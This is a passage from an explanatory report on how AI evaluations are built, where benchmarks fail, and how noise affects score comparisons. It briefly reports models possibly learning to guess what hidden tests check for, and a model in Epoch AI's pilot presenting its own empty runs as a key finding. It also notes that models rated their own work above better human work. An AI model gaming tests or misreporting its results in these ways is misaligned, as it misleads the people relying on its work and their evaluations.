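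OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, with at least six engineers reviewing each one. They found serious faults in 82 tasks (59.4%). About 49 had tests that demanded a particular implementation, 26 had tests for things outside the description, and 7 had other problems. The 138 were the tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, so we would expect faulty tasks to be more common among them than in a random sample. The 82 make up 16% of the full benchmark, but the true share could be higher, since OpenAI didn't audit the other 362 tasks and some of those might have tests that are too easy to pass.

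In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and advised other developers to do the same. One reason was contamination, because the models it tested could recall some of the original fixes. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests a possible strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can make rivals look better. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the tasks are public, and anyone can confirm that the Pylint tests require a function the issue never names.

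Scores kept rising after the audit. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. But Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026), so it must have passed at least 57 of them. GPT-5.2 had earlier solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The models may have seen the fixes in training. They may also have learned to guess what hidden tests require. Erdil describes transcripts in which a model reasons that it hasn't been told which label a test will look for, then picks a likely one. Or the auditors may have wrongly judged some tasks impossible. If either of the first two explanations is right, gains near the top of the scale reflect something other than skill at fixing software.

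As a replacement, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI. Its public set has 731 tasks in four programming languages instead of one, according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI later audited that benchmark too and withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these by running the tests and reading failed attempts, and a researcher made the final decision. Five engineers also reviewed each task separately. The agent-assisted review found 200 broken tasks and the engineers found 249, or 27% and 34% of the benchmark. OpenAI's final estimate was that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

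As expected, many of the faults were the same as before, since SWE-bench Pro also takes its tasks from the history of software projects. The engineers also found that in 9.4% of the tasks, the tests were weak enough for an incomplete solution to pass. Weak tests raise scores and overly strict tests lower them, and you can't tell from the overall score which effect is larger.

### Faulty graders and wrong answers

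CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research by running the original code. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on it. A researcher at Anthropic examined the failures and found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…". Some instructions were ambiguous, and some tasks involved random steps, so nobody could reproduce their results exactly. After the researcher fixed these faults and Anthropic switched to a less restrictive agent harness, the score rose to 95%. The original score greatly understated what the model could do, though Anthropic doesn't say how much each change contributed to the gain.

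Some of the official answers in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult academic questions, were wrong. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published research. The benchmark's makers later examined a similar set of questions and found that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. Reviewers hadn't been required to check the full reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

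The makers probably made this worse by keeping only questions that leading models got wrong, because a question with a wrong official answer easily passes that filter. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong answers, and models correctly answer 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 good questions and nearly all of the 50 bad ones, which raises the error rate from 5% to about 21%. Any eval that selects tasks because models fail them has this problem, so its makers need to check the surviving tasks more carefully than the original ones.

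The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions. Artificial Analysis now uses it in its main index and lists the original among its "legacy" evals, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

### What FrontierCode grades

Even good unit tests (small programs that each check one piece of behaviour) miss a lot of what matters in software. Erdil describes a common fault in pop-up windows built by models. If a user selects text by dragging the mouse and lets go just outside the window, the software treats this as a click outside, closes the window and loses what they typed. A typical test opens the window, enters some text and presses save, so it doesn't catch the fault.

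Erdil says that programmers write tests to catch later changes that break something. They wouldn't accept code just because it passes the tests. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, therefore grades a model's change on whether the project's maintainer would merge it into the software. A maintainer might reject a working change because it is hard to read or alters unrelated code.

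Scores are much lower under this standard. The best score in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison was 49.1%, for Claude Fable 5.2. Claude Fable 5, which passed 95% of SWE-bench Verified, scored 53.5% on the main set of the earlier FrontierCode 1.1, according to OpenAI's table. The tasks also differ, so the stricter standard may explain only part of the gap. Judging whether code should be merged is harder to automate than running a test, and maintainers can disagree about it.

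### How long a hard eval lasts

A well-made eval can still become useless quickly. The table shows scores on four benchmarks that were very hard for the models of their time.

| Benchmark | Early best score | Later best score |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (early 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 23.3% | 80.3% (eight months later) |
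| ARC-AGI-3 | 0.5% (March 2026) | 62.7%, standard harness (September 2026) |

These scores aren't perfectly comparable. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath Tier 4 between the two dates. The early score on Humanity's Last Exam came from a model without tools, so tools account for some of the rise. The later ARC-AGI-3 score belongs to GPT-6 Astra. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model got 99.9% when OpenAI's own software preserved its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. Adjusting for these differences wouldn't change the general picture of rapid progress. FrontierMath Tier 4, for example, went from nearly impossible to nearly solved in 14 months.

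An eval loses much of its value well before models reach 100%. When scores are high, only the hardest and the faulty tasks remain unsolved, so a large improvement in a model may add only a point or two. According to Anthropic, Qodo, which makes code review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because Qodo's short coding tests didn't capture the model's gains on longer work. Qodo then built a new eval with longer tasks.

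Others keep building harder benchmarks. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scored only 12% on its benchmark, released in November 2026. A score this low leaves plenty of room for improvement, provided the tasks are sound. Since SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam both had flawed tasks, a careful buyer would ask how many of the failed tasks a second expert has solved.

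## How does an app builder's use of evals differ from a model developer's?

An app builder tests one product, while a model developer tests a set of weights that may end up in thousands of products. Suppose an online shop builds a support agent on another company's model, and the agent sometimes promises refunds that the shop's policy forbids. The shop can't retrain the model, but it can rewrite the instructions, try another model, or improve retrieval, the search step that finds the relevant policy and adds it to the prompt. It can also make the refund tool reject any payment the policy forbids. That would protect the shop's money, but the agent could still promise a refund and disappoint the customer.

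The model's developer can change the weights, but the change affects every customer. Training the model to consult a person before it acts might solve the shop's problem but annoy programmers who want an agent to work overnight without asking questions. The developer therefore needs evals for both uses, and for many others.

The table shows what usually follows, though laboratories vary.

| | App builder | Model developer |
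|---|---|---|
| What it can change | Prompt, tools, retrieval, agent harness, choice of model | Weights, through the training data and methods |
| Source of tasks | Failures in its own product | Staff, paid experts, data companies, public benchmarks |
| Size | 20 to 50 tasks at first, often 100 or more later | Dozens of evals, many with hundreds of tasks |
| Number of runs | A few trials per task after each change to the product | Up to dozens of trials per task, on many checkpoints |
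| Graders | Checks on the product's own records, and a model that imitates one in-house expert | Tests and rubrics that have to suit many kinds of user |
| Reason for secrecy | The tasks may contain customers' data | Leaked tasks can enter training data or reveal plans |
| Decision | Whether to ship a change or switch models | Which data and methods to keep, and which checkpoint to release |

### From bad conversations to tasks

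Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on product evals, recommend in their guide *AI Evals* that a team start with error analysis, which means reading what its product did. The shop would collect about 100 varied conversations, and one person who understands its customers would read them and note whatever went wrong. That person wouldn't try to explain the failures yet, since that slows the reading. Noting the first failure in each conversation is usually enough, because an early mistake often causes the later ones.

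The reader should review at least 30 conversations alone. After that, an AI agent can search the rest for similar problems, and the reader accepts or rejects each suggestion. Husain and Shankar warn that an agent used earlier can bias the reader towards its guesses. The reader stops when new conversations reveal no new kinds of failure.

Next, the shop sorts the notes into types and counts them. It might get this result:

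| Problem | Conversations out of 100 | What the shop does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Gives no tracking link when asked about a delivery | 14 | Engineers add the missing feature |
| Confirms a refund that never went through | 9 | Code compares confirmations with the refund records |
| Asks for an order number the customer already gave | 8 | Somebody rewrites the prompt and adds a few test conversations |
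| Promises a refund that the policy forbids | 5 | A model grader reads each conversation |

The most common problem here needs no eval, because the model can't send a tracking link if nobody gave it a way to look one up. A team that had started from ready-made metrics, such as "helpfulness", would probably have got a mediocre score without learning that a missing feature explained much of it.

The shop then turns the remaining failures into tasks. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50, because early changes to a product tend to have effects large enough to show up in a small set. In one task, an angry customer wants to return shoes bought 45 days ago, but the shop accepts returns for only 30 days. A second language model plays the customer, since the agent's replies affect what the customer writes next. In another task, the same customer bought the shoes 20 days ago, so an agent can't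 pass by refusing every return.

Several graders can check one conversation. In Anthropic's sketch of a refund task, code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, refunded no more than $100, closed the ticket and finished within ten turns. A model grader checks whether the agent showed empathy, explained the outcome clearly and based its answer on the policy it had looked up.

Anthropic and the two course teachers disagree somewhat about when to write the criteria. Anthropic recommends eval-driven development, which means writing evals for a feature before the agent can handle it. Husain and Shankar would wait to write a detailed rubric until somebody has read real examples. Reviewers with a checklist tend to miss problems that aren't on it, and people change their minds about what good work looks like as they see more of it. In their example, a support agent correctly passes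 refund requests to a human, and the reviewer realises how frustrating customers find this only after reading several conversations. Both approaches seem right for different criteria. The shop knows from the start that refunds have to follow its policy, but it can't predict which correct behaviour will frustrate customers.

### A judge that agrees 95.5% of the time

Product teams often call a model grader a judge. The shop wants a judge that reads a conversation and decides whether the agent promised a forbidden refund. To find out whether the judge works, an expert labels 1,000 conversations, and the shop compares the two sets of verdicts:

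| | Judge flags it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert found a forbidden promise | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Expert found none | 5 | 945 | 950 |

The judge agrees with the expert on 955 of the 1,000 conversations, or 95.5%, but it misses 40 of the 50 failures. The agreement rate is high mostly because failures are rare. A program that passed every conversation without reading it would agree with the expert 95% of the time.

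The shop should therefore measure agreement separately on bad and good conversations. This judge catches 20% of the bad ones and passes 99.5% of the good ones. A builder who saw only the overall agreement, 95.5%, might trust the judge's estimate that 1.5% of conversations contain a forbidden promise, when the real share is 5%.

If the shop knows both rates, it can correct the estimate:

real failure rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false alarm rate)

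Here the false alarm rate is 5/950, or 0.53%, so the corrected failure rate is (1.5 − 0.53) ÷ (20 − 0.53), or 5%. The correction works poorly for a judge this weak. If the true catch rate were 30%, the same number of flags would imply a failure rate of 3.3%. It makes more sense to improve the judge first, perhaps by giving it the refund policy and a few labelled examples.

Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labelled examples for each type of failure, split into three groups. The first group holds 10–20% of the examples, which can be included in the judge's prompt. The builder uses the second group, 40–45%, to refine the prompt and keeps the rest for one final test. The second and third groups should each have 30 to 50 failures and as many successes, if possible.

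At a 5% failure rate, the shop would have to read 1,200 to 2,000 random conversations to collect 60 to 100 forbidden promises. It will probably search for likely cases instead, such as conversations in which the customer mentions a refund and an old order. But this search may turn up mostly obvious failures that are also easy for the judge to catch. The shop still needs a smaller random sample to estimate how common the failure is.

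### Old tasks, new tasks and new models

Once the graders work, the shop runs the tasks whenever it changes the prompt, a tool or the model. It needs both a regression suite and a capability suite. The regression suite has tasks that the agent already handles, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%. The capability suite has tasks that the agent often fails, such as returning only one item from an order split across two deliveries. When the agent handles split orders reliably, those tasks can move into the regression suite.

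Husain and Shankar warn that a team passing 100% of its evals probably isn't challenging its product, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. This is good advice for a capability suite, but it would be an emergency if a support agent began to fail 30% of its regression tasks.

Suppose that a new model comes out, and the shop runs both suites on it with the existing prompt:

| | Current model | New model |
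|---|---|---|
| Capability suite | 45% | 62% |
| Regression suite | 99% | 93% |
| Cost per conversation | 4 cents | 7 cents |

The new model handles difficult cases better but now fails some easy ones. The shop shouldn't reject it yet, because the prompt was written for the old model. Someone reading the failed transcripts might find that the new model follows an old instruction too literally, asking for proof of identity even when a customer only wants the opening hours. If rewording the instruction brings the regression suite back to 99%, the shop still has to decide whether better handling of hard cases is worth three cents a conversation. If hard cases are 2% of its traffic, it might send only those to the new model.

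According to Anthropic, a team with evals can switch to a new model in days, while a team without them faces weeks of testing. Anthropic's teams often build features that work only moderately well, betting that models will improve within a few months. When a new model arrives, running the capability suite quickly shows which of these features now work well.

An eval contains only the situations somebody thought to include, so the shop also has to watch live use. Anthropic recommends reviewing user complaints continually and reading a sample of transcripts every week. In a 2025 talk summarised by AI Engineer, Ankur Goyal, who runs the eval software company Braintrust, suggests running the same graders on live conversations and using the results to choose the next eval tasks. In December, for example, the shop might discover that customers have started asking about returning gifts without a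 receipt, which nobody had tested.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Choosing the model with the highest benchmark scores can fail badly, though in theory it would let an app builder skip much of this. Epoch AI's researchers got results that show this when they tried to find out whether models could do the researchers' own jobs.

*The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes the first round, which gave six models 11 tasks taken from work at Epoch AI, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Staff judged the output by the standards they apply to human employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first, each meeting 65% of the criteria on average.

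Epoch AI would hand a task over to a model only if it scored 100%, so 65% is still a failure. Much of that 65% may also come from the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Fable 5.1 made a graph too crowded to read easily, even though it had many examples of Epoch AI's style. But it usually got a basic type of chart right on the first try, so Epoch AI dropped that task from the test and now partly automates it. An app builder can also decide task by task what to automate.

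Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* reports the results of the second round, from November 2026. None of the six models met the employee standard, not even the two at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied on that index, but on Epoch AI's own work, graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. Models tended to rate their own output above better work by humans, which is another reason for a product team to check its judge's grades against a person's.

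An index can hide such a gap because it includes strengths that a customer may not need in its average. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down the index for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall and set a record in mathematics, but trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. If the software score is a good guide to its work, a company building a coding tool would have chosen the wrong model by using the overall figure.

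Fable 5.2 led Epoch AI's test, but that test is small and covers one unusual employer, so the lead doesn't make it the better model for most companies. Kan and colleagues ranked a different model, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on the 206 professional tasks of GDPx, though they called it bad at software engineering. The shop would learn little from either result about how well a model handles refunds.

### Do product teams need formal evals?

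Willison (2025) considers a robust approach to evals the most important difference between reliable AI systems and ones whose builders just hope they work. In his talk, Goyal named Kevin Weil and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Mike Krieger of Anthropic and the startup investor Garry Tan as enthusiasts, and joked that there must be some truth to it if everybody agreed. But Goyal sells eval software, Husain and Shankar sell a course, and OpenAI and Anthropic benefit when customers can quickly adopt a new model, so the endorsements are weak evidence that evals matter.

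Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, is the best-known example of an app that started without formal evals and became very successful. Its developers used it every day, listened to colleagues and customers, and changed it quickly. Boris Cherny, who created it, told the Latent Space podcast in 2025 that the team had chosen the agent's method for searching code mostly on "vibes", with some help from internal benchmarks.

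Shankar answered such arguments in a 2025 essay, *In Defense of AI Evals, for Everyone*. She argues that teams that skip evals often rely on someone else's. Model developers test and train heavily on programming, so a company building a coding tool starts with a model that is already good at it. She also considers careful daily use by experts an informal kind of error analysis.

She explains why Claude Code's early approach may not suit the shop. Programmers building a programming tool notice its faults as they use it in their own work. The shop's engineers don't normally ask the shop for refunds, and they may not know the returns policy well enough to spot a wrong answer. Claude Code's team also added evals later, first for narrow matters such as brevity and file edits, and then for the tool's tendency to make solutions more complicated than necessary.

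Other teams prefer A/B tests, in which some users get the old version of a product and others get the new one. These can measure what a company cares about most, such as whether customers come back, while tests with simulated customers can't. But an A/B test exposes real users to changes that may be bad, and it needs a lot of traffic. To detect a fall in forbidden promises from 5% to 4%, the shop would need about 6,700 conversations in each group by the usual statistical standards, which would take more than two months at 200 conversations a day. It would also still need the judge to recognise forbidden promises.

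The dispute is partly about what counts as an eval. Husain and Shankar include online experiments and human review, and recommend that, at minimum, one expert spend 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after each significant change. Many teams that say they don't do evals probably do something similar. The real disagreement is over how soon teams should turn what they learn into repeatable tests, and how useful that is. Husain and Shankar report spending 60–80% of development time on error analysis and evaluation in their projects. That share might alarm a small startup, but most of the time goes into understanding failures, and a team without evals still has to do much of that work when customers complain.

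It seems sensible for the shop to read conversations from the first day, write simple code checks for anything involving money, and build an LLM judge only for a failure that is serious and hard to check with code. A/B tests can wait until the shop has enough customers.

### Where the two roles meet

Anthropic and OpenAI develop models and also build apps with them, such as Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic says evals could be the best way for its product and research teams to communicate. If product engineers find that Claude Code keeps adding unnecessary features to a program, they can give researchers a set of tasks and graders, and the researchers can try to train the model to stop.

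Some app builders also develop their own models. Cursor, which makes a popular programming tool, released its own coding model, Composer, in 2025. It tested the model on a private benchmark of real requests from its own engineers, with hand-picked solutions. Like a laboratory, such a company has to keep training and test tasks separate, but it serves only its own users, so it can accept a model that is worse at tasks unrelated to its product, such as writing poetry.

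A company can also pay a laboratory to fine-tune a model for it. OpenAI launched fine-tuning for GPT-4o in 2024, but in May 2026 it announced that it was winding down its fine-tuning platform and had closed it to new users.

Customers can also share their evals with the model developer. Under OpenAI's data-sharing terms, a customer that shares its evals can run up to seven a week for free. A customer that shares data from reinforcement fine-tuning, in which its own grader supplies the reward, pays less to use the resulting model. Sharing is off by default. In a forum thread titled *OpenAI Evaluation is not free*, a user quotes OpenAI's original announcement that it would use the shared evals to improve and test future models. The user had found that running evals from a local copy of the software still cost money.

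The exchange gives OpenAI tasks chosen by people with real products, along with their definition of success. The customer saves some money, and the next model may be better at the customer's work. But competitors can buy the same improved model, and if OpenAI trains on the tasks, the customer can't use them to compare OpenAI's models fairly with a rival's. A careful customer would share some tasks and keep others back.

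It is unclear how much OpenAI has learned this way, and the arrangement may already be over. OpenAI's *Working with evals* announced that the Evals platform would become read-only on 31 October 2026 and shut down on 30 November. Customers can still send OpenAI their results directly. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra quotes a result from an internal testing benchmark for Devin, a coding agent made by Cognition, the company behind FrontierCode.

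## When is a difference between two scores real?

Suppose a laboratory runs two checkpoints once each on the same 500 pass-or-fail tasks. Checkpoint A passes 350 of them, or 70%, and checkpoint B passes 360, or 72%. B may be better, but the difference may also be due to chance.

Luck can affect the difference in two ways. A different set of 500 equally good tasks might have suited A better (task noise), or B might have passed some tasks that it usually fails (run noise). *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls these data noise and prediction noise. More trials per task reduce run noise, because lucky and unlucky attempts average out, but task noise shrinks only with more tasks.

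The AIME results in *Olmo 3* (2025) illustrate task noise. The competition has only 30 questions, so the Olmo team sampled 32 answers to each one, which removed most of the run noise. Even so, the 32B version of Olmo 3 Think scored 76.8% on the 2024 questions and 72.5% on the 2025 ones, while its rival Qwen 3 32B scored 80.8% and 70.9%. Comparing Olmo's 2024 score with Qwen's 2025 score would put Olmo almost six points ahead. On the same questions, Qwen led by 4 points in 2024 and Olmo by 1.6 in 2025.

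Task noise doesn't always matter. NIST's *New Report* (February 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, performance on the exact tasks in the eval, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider set of similar tasks. A company that needs a model to fill in 500 particular forms cares only about benchmark accuracy, so it can ignore task noise. Most people who read a score care about generalized accuracy, which has wider error bars.

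### The error in one score

The usual starting point is Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, who applied standard formulas from other sciences to language models. Miller treats the tasks as a random draw from an unlimited supply. The standard error is roughly how far the measured score typically falls from the score on the whole supply. For *n* pass-or-fail tasks and a pass rate of *p*:

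standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*) = √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 500) = 0.0205, or 2.05 points

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, so checkpoint A's score is 70% give or take 4 points. With one trial per task, this figure already includes both kinds of noise. With *K* trials per task, the formula becomes:

standard error = √((task variance + run variance ÷ *K*) ÷ *n*)

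In the example, the two variances add up to 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If each is half of that, as in a simple model that Wang found to fit many evals, ten trials per task would reduce the standard error from 2.05 to 1.52 points. No number of trials on the same tasks could bring it below 1.45. Running the same 5,000 trials on 5,000 different tasks would reduce it to 0.65.

The share of variance that comes from run noise differs between models. Bjarnason and colleagues ran each of their agents ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. One agent, using the model Devstral-2, averaged 63.5% with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs, so run noise was only about a quarter of the total variance.

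These formulas work badly for small evals. If a model passes all 30 tasks in an eval, they give a standard error of zero, but a model with a true pass rate of 90% would pass all 30 about 4% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues against using such formulas for evals with fewer than a few hundred tasks. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, would put the pass rate of a model that passed all 30 tasks between 89% and 100%.

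### Related tasks

The formula also assumes that the tasks are independent. Suppose the 500 tasks consist of ten tasks on each of 50 websites, and a model always passes all ten on a site or fails all ten. The eval then gives only as much information as 50 independent tasks, and the standard error is 6.5 points instead of 2.05.

Real clusters are rarely so extreme, so Miller uses a formula that measures how closely the tasks in a cluster move together. For each cluster, subtract the overall average from each task's score, add up the results and square the total. Then:

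clustered standard error = √(sum of these squares over all clusters) ÷ *n*

In the example, 35 websites each contribute (10 × 0.3)² = 9 and 15 websites each contribute (10 × 0.7)² = 49. The sum is 1,050, and √1,050 ÷ 500 gives the 6.5 points. If results on tasks from the same website were unrelated, the formula would give about 2.05 points again.

Miller tried this on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and the standard error tripled from 0.44 to 1.34. SWE-bench probably has some of the same problem, since its tasks come from only 12 software projects. Underestimated standard errors seem to be common. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical reported standard errors are 40–60% too small.

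### Comparing two models on the same tasks

If A and B had taken separate sets of 500 tasks, their errors would be independent, and the standard error of the difference would be:

√(2.05² + 2.05²) = 2.9 points

B's two-point lead would then be well within the noise. But A and B took the same tasks, so an unusually easy set would have helped them both. A paired comparison takes this into account by using *r*, the correlation between their results:

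paired standard error = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × *r* × SE_A × SE_B)

With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error is 1.3 points. Counting the tasks on which the checkpoints' results differ gives the same number. Suppose B passes 26 tasks that A fails, and A passes 16 that B fails. The checkpoints get the same result on the other 458 tasks, so those tasks don't help show which is better. The standard error is approximately √(26 + 16) ÷ 500, or 1.3 points. B's lead of 2 points has a confidence interval from about −0.5 to +4.5, so it could still be due to luck, even with the paired comparison.

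A correlation of 0.8 is optimistic when each model has only one trial per task. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score, which implies a correlation of about 0.5. Random variation between runs limits the correlation, because even the same model doesn't pass exactly the same tasks each time. Readers seldom have task-by-task results, but they can use one model's standard error as an estimate of the paired one. For two models tested on the same 500 tasks, a gap of less than about 4 points could easily be luck.

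Pairing is much more powerful when scores are averaged over several trials, because pairing cancels much of the task noise and averaging reduces the run noise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that two typical models must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable without either technique. Pairing or averaging alone reduces this to 8 points, and using both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

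### How many tasks are enough?

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. If B really is 2 points better, 500 paired tasks with a correlation of 0.8 would show a significant gain only about a third of the time. To find how many tasks are needed for 80% power at the 5% significance level, use:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v* ÷ *d*²

Here *d* is the difference to detect, 0.02, and *v* is the variance of the difference on one task. The 1.96 sets the false alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. For pairs with a correlation of 0.8, *v* is 2 × 0.21 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.084.

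| Comparison | Standard error with 500 tasks | Smallest significant gap with 500 tasks | Tasks needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.9 points | 5.7 points | About 8,200 per model |
| Paired, correlation 0.5 | 2.05 points | 4.0 points | About 4,100 |
| Paired, correlation 0.8 | 1.3 points | 2.5 points | About 1,650 |

Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many tasks, so a laboratory that wanted to detect 1-point gains would need about 6,600 tasks even in the best of these cases.

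Miller suggests that a new eval should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example in which detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The example appears to contain a mistake, since Miller uses a variance of 1/9 where its assumptions give 1/12. Correcting this lowers the number to about 730. The example also leaves out run noise. Including it, with Miller's own figure for the noise and one sampled answer per question, raises the number to about 3,600, which few agent evals come close to.

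### How much scores move between runs

The Olmo 3 team measured run noise by testing 14 models three times each. For every eval, they calculated each model's standard deviation across its three runs and averaged the 14 values. The last column below converts each average into the score difference that two runs of the same model would exceed about one time in 20.

| Eval | Standard deviation | Gap exceeded 1 time in 20 |
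|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 1.48 points | 4.1 points |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 1.24 | 3.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.88 | 2.4 |
| AIME 2024, average of 32 runs | 0.54 | 1.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming), average of 10 runs | 0.29 | 0.8 |
| MATH | 0.25 | 0.7 |
| MMLU | 0.22 | 0.6 |

These figures leave out task noise, so they understate the uncertainty for anyone interested in more than these exact questions.

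LiveCodeBench was originally one of the noisy evals. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it has few prompts and takes little compute to run, so the team ran it ten times per model and averaged the scores. Averaging ten runs divides run noise by √10, or about 3.2, which suggests that a single run had a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. It also takes ten times the compute. Evals already took 10–20% of the team's compute while it was developing the recipe for its 7B model, so it couldn't have run every eval ten times.

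More recent measurements look similar. *Jais 3* (2026), the report on a family of Arabic-centred models, found that almost 90% of results varied by less than a point across three runs, and that the most variable evals tended to be small. Scores on agent evals can vary more. In *EvoWeb* (2026), where agents build and update web applications, Claude Opus 4.8 beat Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, but each model's score varied by about 0.025 between runs.

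A model grader probably adds little of this variation. *Vibe Code Bench* (2026) had three models build the same applications five times, and separately had a grader score one fixed set of applications five times. Differences between a model's attempts accounted for about 92% of the variance for two of the models and 74% for the third. Money for extra runs is therefore usually better spent on rerunning the model than on rerunning the grader.

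Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get steadier scores. At temperature zero, a model with a 60% chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly would always get it right, and one with a 40% chance would always get it wrong. This removes run noise but increases task noise, because results differ more from task to task. It can also change what the eval measures. In tests by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent's score fell from 31.4% to 20.4% when they set the temperature to zero. The scores still varied between runs, because the software that serves a model introduces small numerical differences, and an early difference can lead an agent to take different steps later.

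### Noise from the computers

Running more tasks and trials doesn't correct for a difference in hardware. For example, when Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six levels of hardware limits, the limits alone changed the score by as much as 6 points. Under the strictest limits, 5.8% of trials failed because of infrastructure faults. Tripling the limits reduced this to 2.1% but barely changed the score, since most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Raising the limits further reduced these failures by only 1.6 percentage points but raised the score by almost 4 points, because the agents could use methods that needed more memory.

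The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where the score rose by 1.54 points with five times the memory, over 227 tasks with ten trials each. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to change with the time of day, probably because the service was slower when busy, but it hasn't measured this properly. It recommends scepticism about any gap below 3 points on agent leaderboards unless the testers have documented and matched their setups.

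Two companies that report scores on the same benchmark may not have run the same tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems. If a model passed 70% of those 477, its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 67% to 71%.

### Reading a one-point gap

Lambert treats a gap of about one point between scores in two press releases as noise. For two scores near 70% on 500 tasks, the unpaired standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, so two equally good models would differ by at least a point about 73% of the time. The models could still really differ by a point, but the two published scores aren't enough to establish it. On an eval with 10,000 tasks, a one-point gap may be more than chance, but it may come from differences in the prompts, harnesses or time limits the companies used.

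Counting the evals each model wins can also mislead. In an invented example from Miller, one model leads by 2.5 points on MATH and trails by 3.1 on HumanEval and 2.7 on MGSM, a set of school mathematics problems in several languages. Only the lead on MATH, the smallest of the three gaps, is statistically significant, because MATH has 5,000 questions, while HumanEval has 164 and MGSM repeats the same 250 problems in translation. *evalci* (2026), which presents free software for these calculations, reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks weren't significant.

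A laboratory can judge a difference much better than a reader of press releases can, because it has the task-by-task results and can run every checkpoint on the same equipment. It can also change an eval to make it less noisy, and Lambert reports in an earlier Interconnects post, *Building on evaluation quicksand*, that leading laboratories do this. Suppose checkpoint B is truly one point better than A, and the laboratory keeps whichever scores higher. If the standard error of the difference is 2.9 points, it will choose B about 63% of the time. That rises to 78% with a standard error of 1.3 points and 94% with 0.65. A laboratory makes many such choices during a project, and each wrong one can leave a worse method in the final model.

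Wang used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis couldn't distinguish them. A paired analysis put the difference at 1.7 standard errors, still below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints as well raised it to 3.5.

A laboratory can gain statistical power by adding tasks or by running each task more times, and both cost money. Expanding an eval from 500 tasks to 1,650 would cost about $2.9 million at the $2,500 per task that Mercor reported for APEX, but the laboratory would pay for the tasks only once. Running 500 tasks ten times each instead of once would add about $34,000 for every checkpoint at Mechanize's $7.50 per attempt.

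## How do evals guide decisions about pretraining?

Large pretraining runs are usually too expensive to repeat, so developers use small models to compare corpora (collections of training text). They train a small model on each corpus, run evals on these models, and use the corpus that produced the best results to train the large model. According to *Olmo 3*, pretraining the 32B model took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, the chips that do the calculations. Pretraining and post-training together took about 56 days and would cost $2.75 million at $2 per GPU-hour.

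Comparing corpora by training small models on them can fail because small models are bad at most evals. On questions with four options, a small model trained on excellent text and one trained on junk may both score about 25%, the same as guessing. The best corpus for a small model also may not be the best for a large one.

### Do small models pick the right data?

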